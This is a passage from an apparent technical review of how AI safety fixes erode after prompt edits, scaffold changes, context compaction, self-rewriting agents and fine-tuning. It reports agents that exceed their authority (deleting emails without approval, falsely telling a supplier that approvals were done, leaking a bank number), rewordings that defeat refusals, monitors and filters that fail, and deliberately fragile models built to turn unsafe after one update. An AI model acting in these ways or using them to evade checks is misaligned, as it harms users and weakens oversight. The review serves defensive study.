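Most prompt edits aim to improve a product, and sometimes they do so while worsening a behaviour nobody was watching. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested several common prompt additions on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model had 30 cases in each of three tasks: extracting data in a strict format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions such as word limits. The results for Qwen 2.5 show the trade-offs most clearly.

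| Prompt | Extraction | Citations | Instructions | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| Short reminder to follow instructions | 4 | 24 | 20 | 48 |
| Generic rules in the user's message | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 |
| Guidance written to avoid conflicts | 25 | 21 | 23 | 69 |

The generic rules hardly changed the total, but correct citation answers fell from 26 to 9, so at least 17 cases were negative flips. Commey put these rules in the user's message, so this loss, the largest, did not come from a system prompt edit. The improved system prompt also reduced correct citation answers, from 26 to 16, but it raised the total by 15, so a developer who looked only at the total would probably have shipped it.

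Llama 3 reacted differently. The generic rules raised its citation score from 19 to 22 out of 30, and the improved system prompt lowered it from 19 to 16. Differences of three cases could easily be chance, particularly as each case ran only once. The extraction gains are partly due to a weak baseline, which let the models wrap their data in extra text.

Commey describes the results as a local demonstration, not a law of prompting. The models are old and small, one person wrote both the prompts and the tests, and the citation checks covered only markers and expected words, not whether the sources supported each claim. Even so, the loss matters for a product like the pharmacy's assistant, which must base its answers on a leaflet. An edit that makes answers tidier could also make the model less likely to use that leaflet properly.

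An instruction to pursue a goal can have a larger effect. *ManagerBench* (2025) tests whether models put operational goals ahead of avoiding harm. Adding a short instruction to achieve the goal and treat nothing else as important lowered Gemini's score for avoiding harm by 55 points. GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell less. The instruction was much blunter than most companies would write, and these models are no longer current. Still, developers often urge agents to finish tasks without interruption, and they could test whether these milder instructions have a similar but smaller effect.

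### Refusals that vary without any prompt edit

Before attributing a failure to an edit, a team needs to know how stable the behaviour was beforehand. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took about 65 harmful requests that GPT-4o had refused and about 65 that GPT-4.1 had refused, then tried 25 small rewordings of each. The models refused over 94% of the reworded requests, but GPT-4o answered at least one rewording, fully or in part, for 27.7% of the original requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%.

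Both results can be true because most requests never failed, while a minority failed repeatedly. If GPT-4o's 4.4% failure rate had applied equally to every request, about two thirds of them would have failed at least once in 25 tries. The kind of content requested also predicted failure better than the style of the rewording did.

Heverin changed the user's request, not the system prompt. The study shows that one refused request is weak evidence of a working fix, but it doesn't show that editing the system prompt undoes refusals. A later complaint might look like a regression even though the fix never covered the wording of that request.

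The same inconsistency affects harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) used five paraphrases of each of 2,000 requests to find cases where a model accepted one version and refused another. Mistral 7B had a false refusal rate of 4.65%, and Qwen 3 8B had a rate of 4.66%. But by the paper's measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals strongly contradicted its treatment of similar requests, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The measure relies partly on each model's own probabilities, which may not be comparable between models. Still, a stable average refusal rate is poor evidence that a prompt edit didn't change how a model treats individual requests.

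### Which prompt fixes look fragile

A fix that makes the model more cautious in general is probably the easiest to lose. It lowers the threshold for refusal, and later edits for a friendlier tone or more direct answers can raise it again. Neither the fix nor the later edits have to mention the original failure. The developer who makes the edits may even see better results, because false refusals are far more common than dangerous requests.

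Fixes also look fragile when they are one item in a long list, or when they depend on detailed conditions that an editor could condense. A rule that asks the model to do something extra, such as cite a source or ask a question, can conflict with an edit that demands short or neatly formatted replies. Developers can search a prompt for such conflicts, and Patsakis and colleagues recommend automatic checks for contradictory instructions and outdated references. Those checks would not find a rule that fails because the prompt contains too many others.

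It is less clear which prompt fixes last. Explicit instructions made models refuse more readily than vague ones did, but Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test whether explicit instructions hold up better after later edits. Their results suggest that if a model can't tell dangerous requests from safe ones, a prompt can help only a little, and a company may need a different model or further training.

None of these experiments tested whether a known failure, once fixed, returned after a routine edit. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested agents on the same scenarios with three endings to the system prompt: no addition, a safety instruction, or encouragement to call tools early and often. The encouragement resembles an ordinary product edit, but it was never added to a prompt that already contained the safety instruction, so the study didn't test whether such an edit would weaken that instruction.

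Automated prompt editing comes closer to tracking what each change breaks. *SEPO* (2026) describes software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve its results. After an edit, the software finds the training cases that the edit newly broke and uses them to guide the next one. These cases are negative flips, but the software uses them to raise a task score, not to protect a safety fix.

The closest design is for agents that update their own skills, the stored procedures they use for recurring tasks. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) describes a system that turns a skill's past behaviour into tests and reruns them when the skill changes. In an audit of 600 updates, half of them harmful, the system missed 11% of the harmful updates and wrongly rejected 8% of the rest. When the recorded behaviour was itself wrong, the tests sometimes blocked the correct repair, a problem that a safety team could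 also face. In a trial with deliberately faulty records, the tests blocked 31% of correct repairs, and a procedure for retiring bad tests reduced this to 8%.

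## Experiments that change the scaffold or the context

The scaffold assembles the model's input, so a new scaffold can change that input even when the model and system prompt stay the same. It may split a question into parts, summarise a long conversation or filter retrieved documents. Researchers have tested all three changes, as well as agents that rewrite parts of their own scaffold.

### Six models in four configurations

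Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave the same test questions to six models, first directly and then through three simple scaffolds:

- **ReAct:** the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search or a notepad before it answers.
- **Critic:** a second copy of the model checks the answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** one call splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

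The questions came from four safety tests with 2,617 cases in all. BBQ checks for social bias in questions about short passages, TruthfulQA checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, and a sycophancy test checks whether they agree with opinions the user just expressed. These three are multiple choice. The fourth test combines XSTest and OR-Bench, with 375 harmless requests that the model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse. A language model grades those replies.

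Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis later. Gringras lists the departures from that plan, including a sycophancy test added after realising that the original questions tested factual knowledge. The final analysis covers 60,112 answers and excludes 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the intended Gemini 3 Pro.

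Across all the tests, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. ReAct and the critic stayed within two points of direct answers, a margin Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions. But a wrong answer on TruthfulQA counts as unsafe, so many of these failures would not be dangerous.

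### How the answer options disappeared

Suppose a passage says that a grandfather and his grandson were trying to book a taxi, and the question asks which of them struggled with the app. The options are the grandfather, the grandson and "cannot be determined". In this invented example, map-reduce could go wrong as follows:

1. The splitting call reads the whole question and writes sub-questions, such as "Who is more likely to struggle with an app?"
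2. A worker reads only that sub-question. It never sees the option "cannot be determined", so it guesses the grandfather.
3. The final call reads the original question with all its options, plus the worker's confident guess. It can still choose the right answer, but the guess may sway it.

Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs to see which calls received the options. Option markers appeared in 75 inputs to the splitting call and 75 inputs to the final call. They appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third.

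On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, putting the answer options back into every worker's input recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2. It recovered none for Llama 4, so the missing options don't explain all of the loss.

Unlike the options, the system prompt reached the workers but not the splitting call, which had its own prompt. If the pharmacy adopted this design, the call that divides up the parent's message would lack the line about asking for the last dose. It could produce the question "What is the usual dose of paracetamol for a four-year-old?" and leave out the dose given two hours ago. A worker could then answer that question correctly and still contribute to a dangerous reply.

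Not every map-reduce scaffold works this way. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's version scored 28 points below the comparison run. A version built with LangChain, a common agent toolkit, also showed its workers the original question and scored only 4 points below. The sample is small, but it suggests that we can tell little about a scaffold's safety from its general type.

### What the average hides

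The two scaffolds that looked harmless on average still changed results on individual tests. The table shows the change relative to direct answers, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| Test | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| TruthfulQA | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| Sycophancy | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5 | 0 | +7 |

The critic's loss on BBQ came from questions that the passage answered, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Accuracy rose slightly on the ambiguous questions. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and changed only the strength of the scaffold's instruction to check for bias. The strongest wording lowered BBQ accuracy for all six models, by between 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, and made models more likely to say that an answer was unknown when the passage gave it.

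The overall improvement on XSTest and OR-Bench masks a decline in safety for Llama 4. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%), but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%), which is about 14 more failures among 125 requests. These requests have no answer options, so missing options can't explain the decline. This is the study's closest result to a lost safety fix, though nobody had fixed those particular failures beforehand.

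The models also differed widely from one another.

| Model | Change under map-reduce, all tests | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | Non-sycophantic answers, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −15.5 points | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | no result | no result |

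On the same sycophancy questions, Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8, while the average for all five models barely moved. One possible reason is that the splitting call sometimes copied the user's political leaning, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus did this for 50.4% of questions and Llama 4 for 25.8%, and answers were more sycophantic when it happened. Gringras found this pattern after the fact and does not treat it as proof. A company can't assume that a scaffold will affect its model the same way it affected another company's.

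Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. When Opus is excluded, the average loss under map-reduce is 5.6 points, so the main result does not depend on that model. But the scaffolds are much simpler than commercial ones, and the models date from February 2026.

### When a score falls after a scaffold change

Gringras warns that the 7.3-point loss does not necessarily mean the models became less safe. To test how much question format matters, Gringras gave five models 220 questions with and without answer options. Without the options, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% and the BBQ score rose from 94.3% to 99.2%, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. Part of these differences may come from the grading, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open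 ones.

If a safety score drops after a scaffold change, the team should therefore first read the exact text that each model call received. Gringras found two faults this way while testing commercial frameworks. The software had left out BBQ's answer options, so no model ever chose "unknown" and the frameworks seemed to make the models severely biased. The grading program also mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer letter, and fixing this shrank a 48-point gap between two frameworks to 15 points.

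If some text is missing, the team can restore it and rerun the same cases with the same grader. If performance recovers, that would suggest that the scaffold needs repair and that retraining the model would waste effort. The failure may still affect users, though. If the scaffold also omits the time of the last dose in the live product, the parent gets a bad answer even if the model would have handled the full question well.

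A scaffold change can also cause negative flips that barely show in the average. On factual questions about AI, map-reduce changed the verdict on 30.9% of answers but lowered the average by only 0.8 points, so about 16% of the answers must have been negative flips.

### Summaries that leave out instructions

The Claude Code bug discarded the model's reasoning by mistake, but scaffolds for long tasks also discard text on purpose. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read, the scaffold replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. The model can no longer see anything the summary omits.

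Safety instructions seem especially easy to lose during compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and coding agents and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover the state of its project by rereading the files, but a user's warning may exist only in the conversation.

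*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which an agent was sorting a user's inbox under a constraint on how it should proceed. The compaction summary left out the constraint and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. On one of the study's test sets, at most 28.6% of such constraints survived compaction.

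*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this kind of deletion from the gradual weakening of a rule that is still present in a long conversation. A developer can detect a deletion by searching the summary for the rule, and could have the scaffold add the rule back after every compaction. Adding it back may not help if the rule is still present but the model no longer follows it.

The inbox case resembles silent reintroduction because an ordinary housekeeping step removed a protection without warning. But the protection was a user's instruction for one task, not a fix for a known failure.

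### Filters that read retrieved documents

Extra text can also weaken a filter. A filter normally checks only the user's question, but an engineer might move it to a later point in the scaffold, where it also receives retrieved documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on five filter models: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two open OpenAI models that the researchers adapted as filters.

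One experiment added five relevant Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and tested whether safety filters changed their verdicts. The passages were harmless and the questions were unchanged, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. On average, the filters changed their verdict on 10.9% of the questions, with a range of 3% to 24%. About 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the share of harmful questions that the filters let through rose by 7.3 percentage points.

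Filters that check replies were also unstable. Their verdicts changed in 8.4% of cases on average (range 5% to 15%). The researchers labelled 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% undid a correct verdict. Verdicts also changed more often for some models' replies than for others, so replacing the model that writes the replies may weaken the filter too.

Length was probably not the main cause, since a single document changed many verdicts and further documents changed few more. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts. On harmless questions, most changes in the question filters' verdicts were corrections from "unsafe" to "safe". Harmless encyclopedia text therefore seems to push these filters towards "safe", with the same trade-off as a softer system prompt.

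She and her colleagues tried two remedies. More reasoning effort reduced the flip rate of the larger OpenAI model by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on replies. Telling the filters to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five question filters it increased the share of flips that were harmful. Keeping the documents out of the filter's input would avoid the problem for harmful questions, though a company may also need to check the documents for hidden commands. Newer filters may be more stable.

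### Agents that rewrite themselves

When agents edit their own instructions, memory or tools during use, no engineer reviews the change. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated personal assistant that had access to a fictional user's email, calendar, and bank and health records.

In each test, the agent first did ordinary tasks and could then save lessons from the user's feedback. The researchers then froze the agent and gave it new tasks that it could complete safely. A copy that had never changed itself did the same tasks. The researchers tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

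| What the agent could rewrite | Safety failures in 240 tests |
|---|---|
| Tools and skills | 134 (55.8%) |
| Standing rules | 93 (38.8%) |
| Memory | 89 (37.1%) |

The agents that rewrote themselves also completed more of these tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%.

The researchers repeatedly revised the tasks to find cases where the changed agent failed and the unchanged one did not, so the failure rates do not estimate how often this happens in normal use. This selection is also why the unchanged agent had no failures in the final set. A fairer comparison includes every version they tried, and there the increase is much smaller but still clear. The changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24.3%).

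Failures from rewritten rules often involved words such as "always", "default" or "all future". An agent running on Grok 4.3 gave itself a permanent rule to "ALWAYS include the subscriber's complete member ID, group number" and other details in benefits and insurance paperwork. The user later asked for a casual message telling a friend that she might be late for dinner, and said to include her insurance and banking details. The agent put her bank account number in the message. The unchanged copy stayed safe when given the same request.

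Das and colleagues report that broad new rules often took priority over the safety section at the start of the agents' instructions, as a competing line in a system prompt can. One agent, running on Kimi K2.5, turned "approval needed" into an instruction to assume the usual authority, then told a supplier's coordinator that internal approvals were complete.

The evidence about any single rule is weaker than the evidence about self-modification in general, because the researchers compared agents that had changed themselves with agents that had not, but did not remove rules one at a time to measure their effects. No one had fixed a known failure before the agents began to change, either. The experiment still shows why testing at release is not enough for such agents, since an agent can pass every test and later write itself a harmful rule.

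Tools were the riskiest thing to rewrite, partly because an error in a tool's code repeats every time the agent uses the tool. One agent wrote a tool for planning hiking trips that showed booking references unless the agent told it to hide them. Such faults are also harder to spot in the agent's reasoning. A monitor that read Kimi's reasoning caught about 90% of harmful outputs caused by changes to rules or memory, but only 54.8% of those caused by changes to tools.

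*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of saved skills more cleanly by erasing everything between tasks except the agent's skill library, then giving the agent harmless tasks in a new session. Harm carried over in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method. But the agents had learned some of their skills from malicious tasks, so the experiment tested an attack rather than a routine change. Checking skills both when the agent saved them and when it retrieved them reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. The checks also made the agent less useful in that session, because removing an unsafe step sometimes removed steps that later tasks needed.

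## Experiments that update the model beneath a fix

Editing the prompt can't delete a fix that a company has trained into a model's weights. But companies keep training their models, and their customers often fine-tune them, which means training them further on examples of a particular job. The pharmacy might fine-tune its assistant on past conversations so that it sounds more like the staff. This training could weaken a safety fix even if none of the conversations contained dangerous advice.

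### Harmless training can weaken refusals

This risk has been known since 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that got the worst rating.

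| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Adding refusal examples to the training data helped only partly. With 250 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. Safety consistently degraded more in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others.

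Newer models show the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly downloadable models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of those versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The type of training data made a large difference. Most versions used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Across seven of the models, training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 points. School maths problems and medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points, though the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2. Fine-tuning all the weights on everyday instructions or coding tasks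 did more damage, and those versions complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with different random seeds, compliance also varied, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A team that retrains a model on the same data therefore can't assume the new copy is as safe as the one it tested.

Researchers disagree about how harmful such training is. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on the same maths problems, but in Cao and colleagues' tests the model complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after this training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that the measured effect on Llama 3.1 8B's safety depended on which set of harmful requests they used. They also found that maths training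 made Qwen 3 4B safer, cutting its harmful replies from 27.0% to 8.5%.

In their experiments, safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the training data and then improved. Qi and colleagues' main results come from a single pass, and Cao and colleagues trained each version on only 1,600 examples. Both studies may therefore overstate how much safety is lost after longer training.

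Training that aims to reduce false refusals may be especially risky. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless requests that the models tended to refuse at first. Under some conditions, the models then complied with harmful requests more often. Wang and colleagues rewrote the harmless requests to provoke refusals, but a company that collects complaints about false refusals could gather similar examples. Training on them could undo a safety fix even though every example is harmless.

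### What the model still recognises

Like a prompt edit, fine-tuning could weaken either a model's recognition of harmful requests or its readiness to refuse them. To find out which, Cao and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input instead of its text. They trained the probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

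Chat models read text in small pieces called tokens, and a few standard tokens after the user's request mark the start of the model's turn. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, the internal numbers for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless requests, and had moved furthest for the requests that the model went on to answer.

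*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that produces refusals. If so, a repair might not need to reteach the model what is harmful. But Cao and colleagues did not show that the shift causes the lost refusals or try to restore them.

### Two models with identical answers

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that no test of a model's answers can guarantee that the model will stay safe after an update. They start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a request and a reply that the model must not give. A model is aligned if it gives none of these replies. It is robust to a set of training data V if it still gives none of them after one training step on V, whatever the size of the step. That step changes the weights θ to

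θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

Here L is the model's error on V, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α is the step size. Under the theorem's mild conditions, a model can be aligned without being robust for any non-empty O and V. Nobody can rule this out by asking the model questions, even an unlimited number.

The proof works because different weights can give the same outputs. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by one weight and then by a second. The output equals the input whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so no test of its outputs can distinguish the two versions.

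A training step affects them differently, because the change in each weight depends on the size of the other. Suppose the step reduces each weight by 0.1 times the other weight:

Weights 1 and 1: (1 − 0.1 × 1) × (1 − 0.1 × 1) = 0.81

Weights 10 and 0.1: (10 − 0.1 × 0.1) × (0.1 − 0.1 × 10) ≈ −8.99

For an input of 1, the first version now gives 0.81 and the second gives −8.99, although both learned from the same example.

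Bakman and colleagues hide forbidden replies in a model so that they appear only after another training step. They write one layer of the network as two matrices, W₁ and W₂, and replace them with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹. A and its inverse cancel out, so every answer stays the same, but A changes the effect of the next training step. If the network has enough spare weights, they can choose A so that a step on the training data V produces a particular forbidden reply. The number of replies they can hide grows with the number of spare weights.

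They also built fragile versions of two real models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The training rewarded each model for behaving well before a single training step on 32 harmless Alpaca examples and badly after it. The table shows how often the Llama versions replied safely to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Llama 3.2 3B | Before the step | After the same Alpaca examples | After other Alpaca examples | After Dolly | After maths problems |
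|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Deliberately fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |

The fragile version looked almost as safe as the original until the update. Unlike the theorem's construction, it wasn't identical to the original, so a more thorough test might have told them apart. The method also failed when the step was a tenth of the size, because the resulting model was already unsafe before the update.

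Bakman and colleagues made the models fragile on purpose, so their results do not show that routine updates often destroy fixes. They leave open whether ordinary training ever makes models fragile in the same way. The original Llama hardly changed after one step, but the original Mistral's share of safe replies fell from 85.2% to 78.6% in the worst case. The practical danger is clearest for a company that fine-tunes a model from a supplier it doesn't fully trust. But the theorem means that good test results before an update can't replace testing afterwards.

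### Filters that read internal numbers

A company can use a probe as a filter with little extra computation, because the probe reads numbers that the model has already computed. But an update to the model can change those numbers. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this problem in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), using a filter for toxic comments. The filter read embeddings, the lists of numbers with which small Qwen models represented each comment. The researchers altered these embeddings rather than updating a model, and in most tests they did so by adding random noise.

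The filter's score, called AUC, is how often it rated a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and the filter started at 85% to 90%. The noise level σ is the typical change to each number in the embedding, after the embedding is scaled to length 1. Below σ = 0.01 the filter lost less than 5% of its AUC, but above 0.02 it was close to guessing.

The filter's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of its wrong verdicts were made with high confidence. Such a filter draws a boundary between toxic and harmless embeddings and is more confident the further a comment lies from it, so noise that moves a comment far onto the wrong side can produce a confident error. Someone who monitored only average confidence could easily miss the failure, but testing the filter on comments with known labels would reveal it.

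The drift that broke the filter is larger than the one degree or so that Sahoo and colleagues describe. Random changes of 0.02 to each of an embedding's 896 numbers add up to about 0.6 times the embedding's length (0.02 × √896), which would turn it by roughly 31 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently and that the size of the drift in live products is unknown.

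Cao and colleagues tested their probes after real fine-tuning, and the probes stayed more accurate at one token position than at the other. At the last token of the request, the original probes still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version. At the last token before the reply, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. A filter that used probes at that position would tend to fail at the same time as the refusals it was meant to back up. The probes were less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources, even before fine-tuning.

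A check based on AUC could miss this failure. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as stale if its AUC falls by at least 5 points. At the last token before the reply, the AUC of Cao and colleagues' probes started at 100% and never fell below 98.1%, so none would count as stale. The probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, but many harmful requests now scored below the old blocking threshold. Setting a new threshold could repair such a filter without retraining it.

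A probe may also remain usable when the model is replaced with a close relative. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to models derived from them, and reports that the probes transferred to the versions trained on another model's outputs. According to *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a probe typically needs new labelled examples when the new model has a different vendor, size or architecture.

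Filters that read only text avoid this dependence. They have their own weights, so a filter that checks only the parent's question gives the same result whichever model answers it. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that monitors that don't read a model's internal numbers are easier to reuse but can't detect what happens inside the model before it replies.

Updating a model can still affect a text filter that checks its replies. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on multiple-choice questions, the model often replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard wrongly classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

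### Removable patches

A company could keep a fix in a separate patch instead of changing the model's weights. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that is a trained prefix placed before the user's text. The prefix works like a short system prompt but consists of 50 lists of numbers instead of words. Training adjusts only those numbers, first so that the patched model imitates a safer model's replies and then so that it favours those replies over the original model's. The company can remove the patch at any time.

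For Llama 2 7B, the patch added 0.003% to the model's parameters and 2.5% inference overhead. It reduced toxicity by 69%, compared with 73% for a LoRA fix that added 24% overhead.

Combining patches was much less successful. On 120 difficult prompts, Llama 2 had a toxic rate of 100% without a patch and 43% with one. Arif and colleagues then tried three ways to add a fix for gender bias:

- Training the same patch further, with toxicity examples mixed in, raised the toxic rate to 58%.
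- Adding a second patch after the first raised it to 83%.
- Averaging the numbers in two separate patches raised it to 100%.

In this experiment, a change made for another purpose brought back a failure that an earlier fix had reduced. This is close to silent reintroduction, but the researchers were still measuring toxicity, so the failure did not return unnoticed.

Arif and colleagues trained each patch for a model whose weights stayed fixed, so their results don't show whether a patch still works after the model is updated. A patch also won't fit a new model that uses vectors of a different length.

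### Updates within guaranteed limits

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead limit how far an update can move the weights. Their method works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a property to protect, such as a minimum accuracy on stored test cases.
2. The software finds a range for each weight so that the property holds for every combination of weights within the ranges. To check this, it carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network and calculates a worst case.
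3. After training on new data, the software moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest limit.

If a weight's allowed range is 0.45 to 0.58 and training moves it to 0.70, the software sets it to 0.58. The guarantee holds whatever the new training data contains. This doesn't contradict *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, because the software inspects the weights rather than relying only on the model's answers.

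The stored cases also need to be representative, and the developer has to allow for chance. Under the method's formula, a developer who wants to promise a failure rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence needs a worst-case failure rate of no more than about 6.1% on 1,000 randomly chosen cases.

The method's main drawback is that it limits how much the model can learn. In one test on handwritten digits, a model kept within ordinary limits reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Using sample data from that task to choose which 82.5% of the weights to freeze raised accuracy to 73%. The worst-case estimates also become less precise in deeper networks, which can leave the early layers almost unable to change. The language experiments updated only one layer on top of fixed embeddings, for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and did not test whether the method can protect refusals in a complete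 chat model.

Methods without a guarantee have drawbacks too. SafeLoRA adjusts a LoRA update to preserve the weight changes that originally made the model safer. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, its safest setting cut Llama 3.2 1B's harmful replies from 10.8% to 6.0% after training on science questions, but accuracy fell from 55.4% to 46.3%. For Qwen 3 8B, accuracy fell by about 10 points and harmful replies rose slightly.

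### What each fix depends on

None of these studies put the same fix in both a prompt and the weights, then updated the model to see which version lasted longer. The evidence suggests that further training can weaken a fix trained into the weights, while editing the prompt can weaken or remove a fix written there.

The table lists what each type of fix depends on. The entries about replacing the model under a patch or a guarantee are inferences, because neither study tested that.

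| Fix | What it depends on | Routine change that can remove that support |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Weights that turn recognition of a harmful request into a refusal | Fine-tuning, even on harmless data |
| System prompt line | Its presence, few competing instructions and a model that follows it | Shortening the prompt, adding rules or replacing the model |
| Scaffold step | The necessary text reaching every model call | Splitting tasks differently or summarising the conversation |
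| Filter that reads text | Text similar to what it was trained on | Adding retrieved documents or using a model that writes differently |
| Filter that reads internal numbers | Numbers that stay on the same side of its threshold | Fine-tuning or replacing the model |
| Higher reasoning effort | The default setting | Lowering the default to speed up replies |
| Removable patch | The model it was trained for and no interference from other patches | Adding another patch or replacing the model |
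| Guaranteed limits on weights | Every update staying within the limits | Skipping the final correction or replacing the model |

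## Turning red-team findings into lasting tests

A regression test checks the system's answers, so it can expose a lost fix whether the cause was a new prompt, scaffold, filter or model. Red-teaming finds failures worth testing for. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, divides the work into exploration, in which testers search for inputs that make the system break its rules, and consolidation, in which they turn some of those inputs into reproducible cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise ends its red-team process with a stored test suite that every new deployment must pass.

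A red-team finding is usually one bad answer in one conversation, which makes a poor test by itself. The team has to add to it, as another invented example from the pharmacy shows.

### From one bad answer to a stored case

A tester plays a hurried customer. She asks about opening hours and delivery, then tells the assistant to keep its answers short. Finally, she writes that her son has a headache and asks how much paracetamol he can have. The assistant recommends two 500 mg tablets, an adult dose, without asking the son's age.

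The team first replays the conversation 200 times in the same configuration. The assistant gives a dose without asking in 24 of the runs, or 12%. The team needs this rate to tell later whether a fix worked or the failure just didn't appear on the next try.

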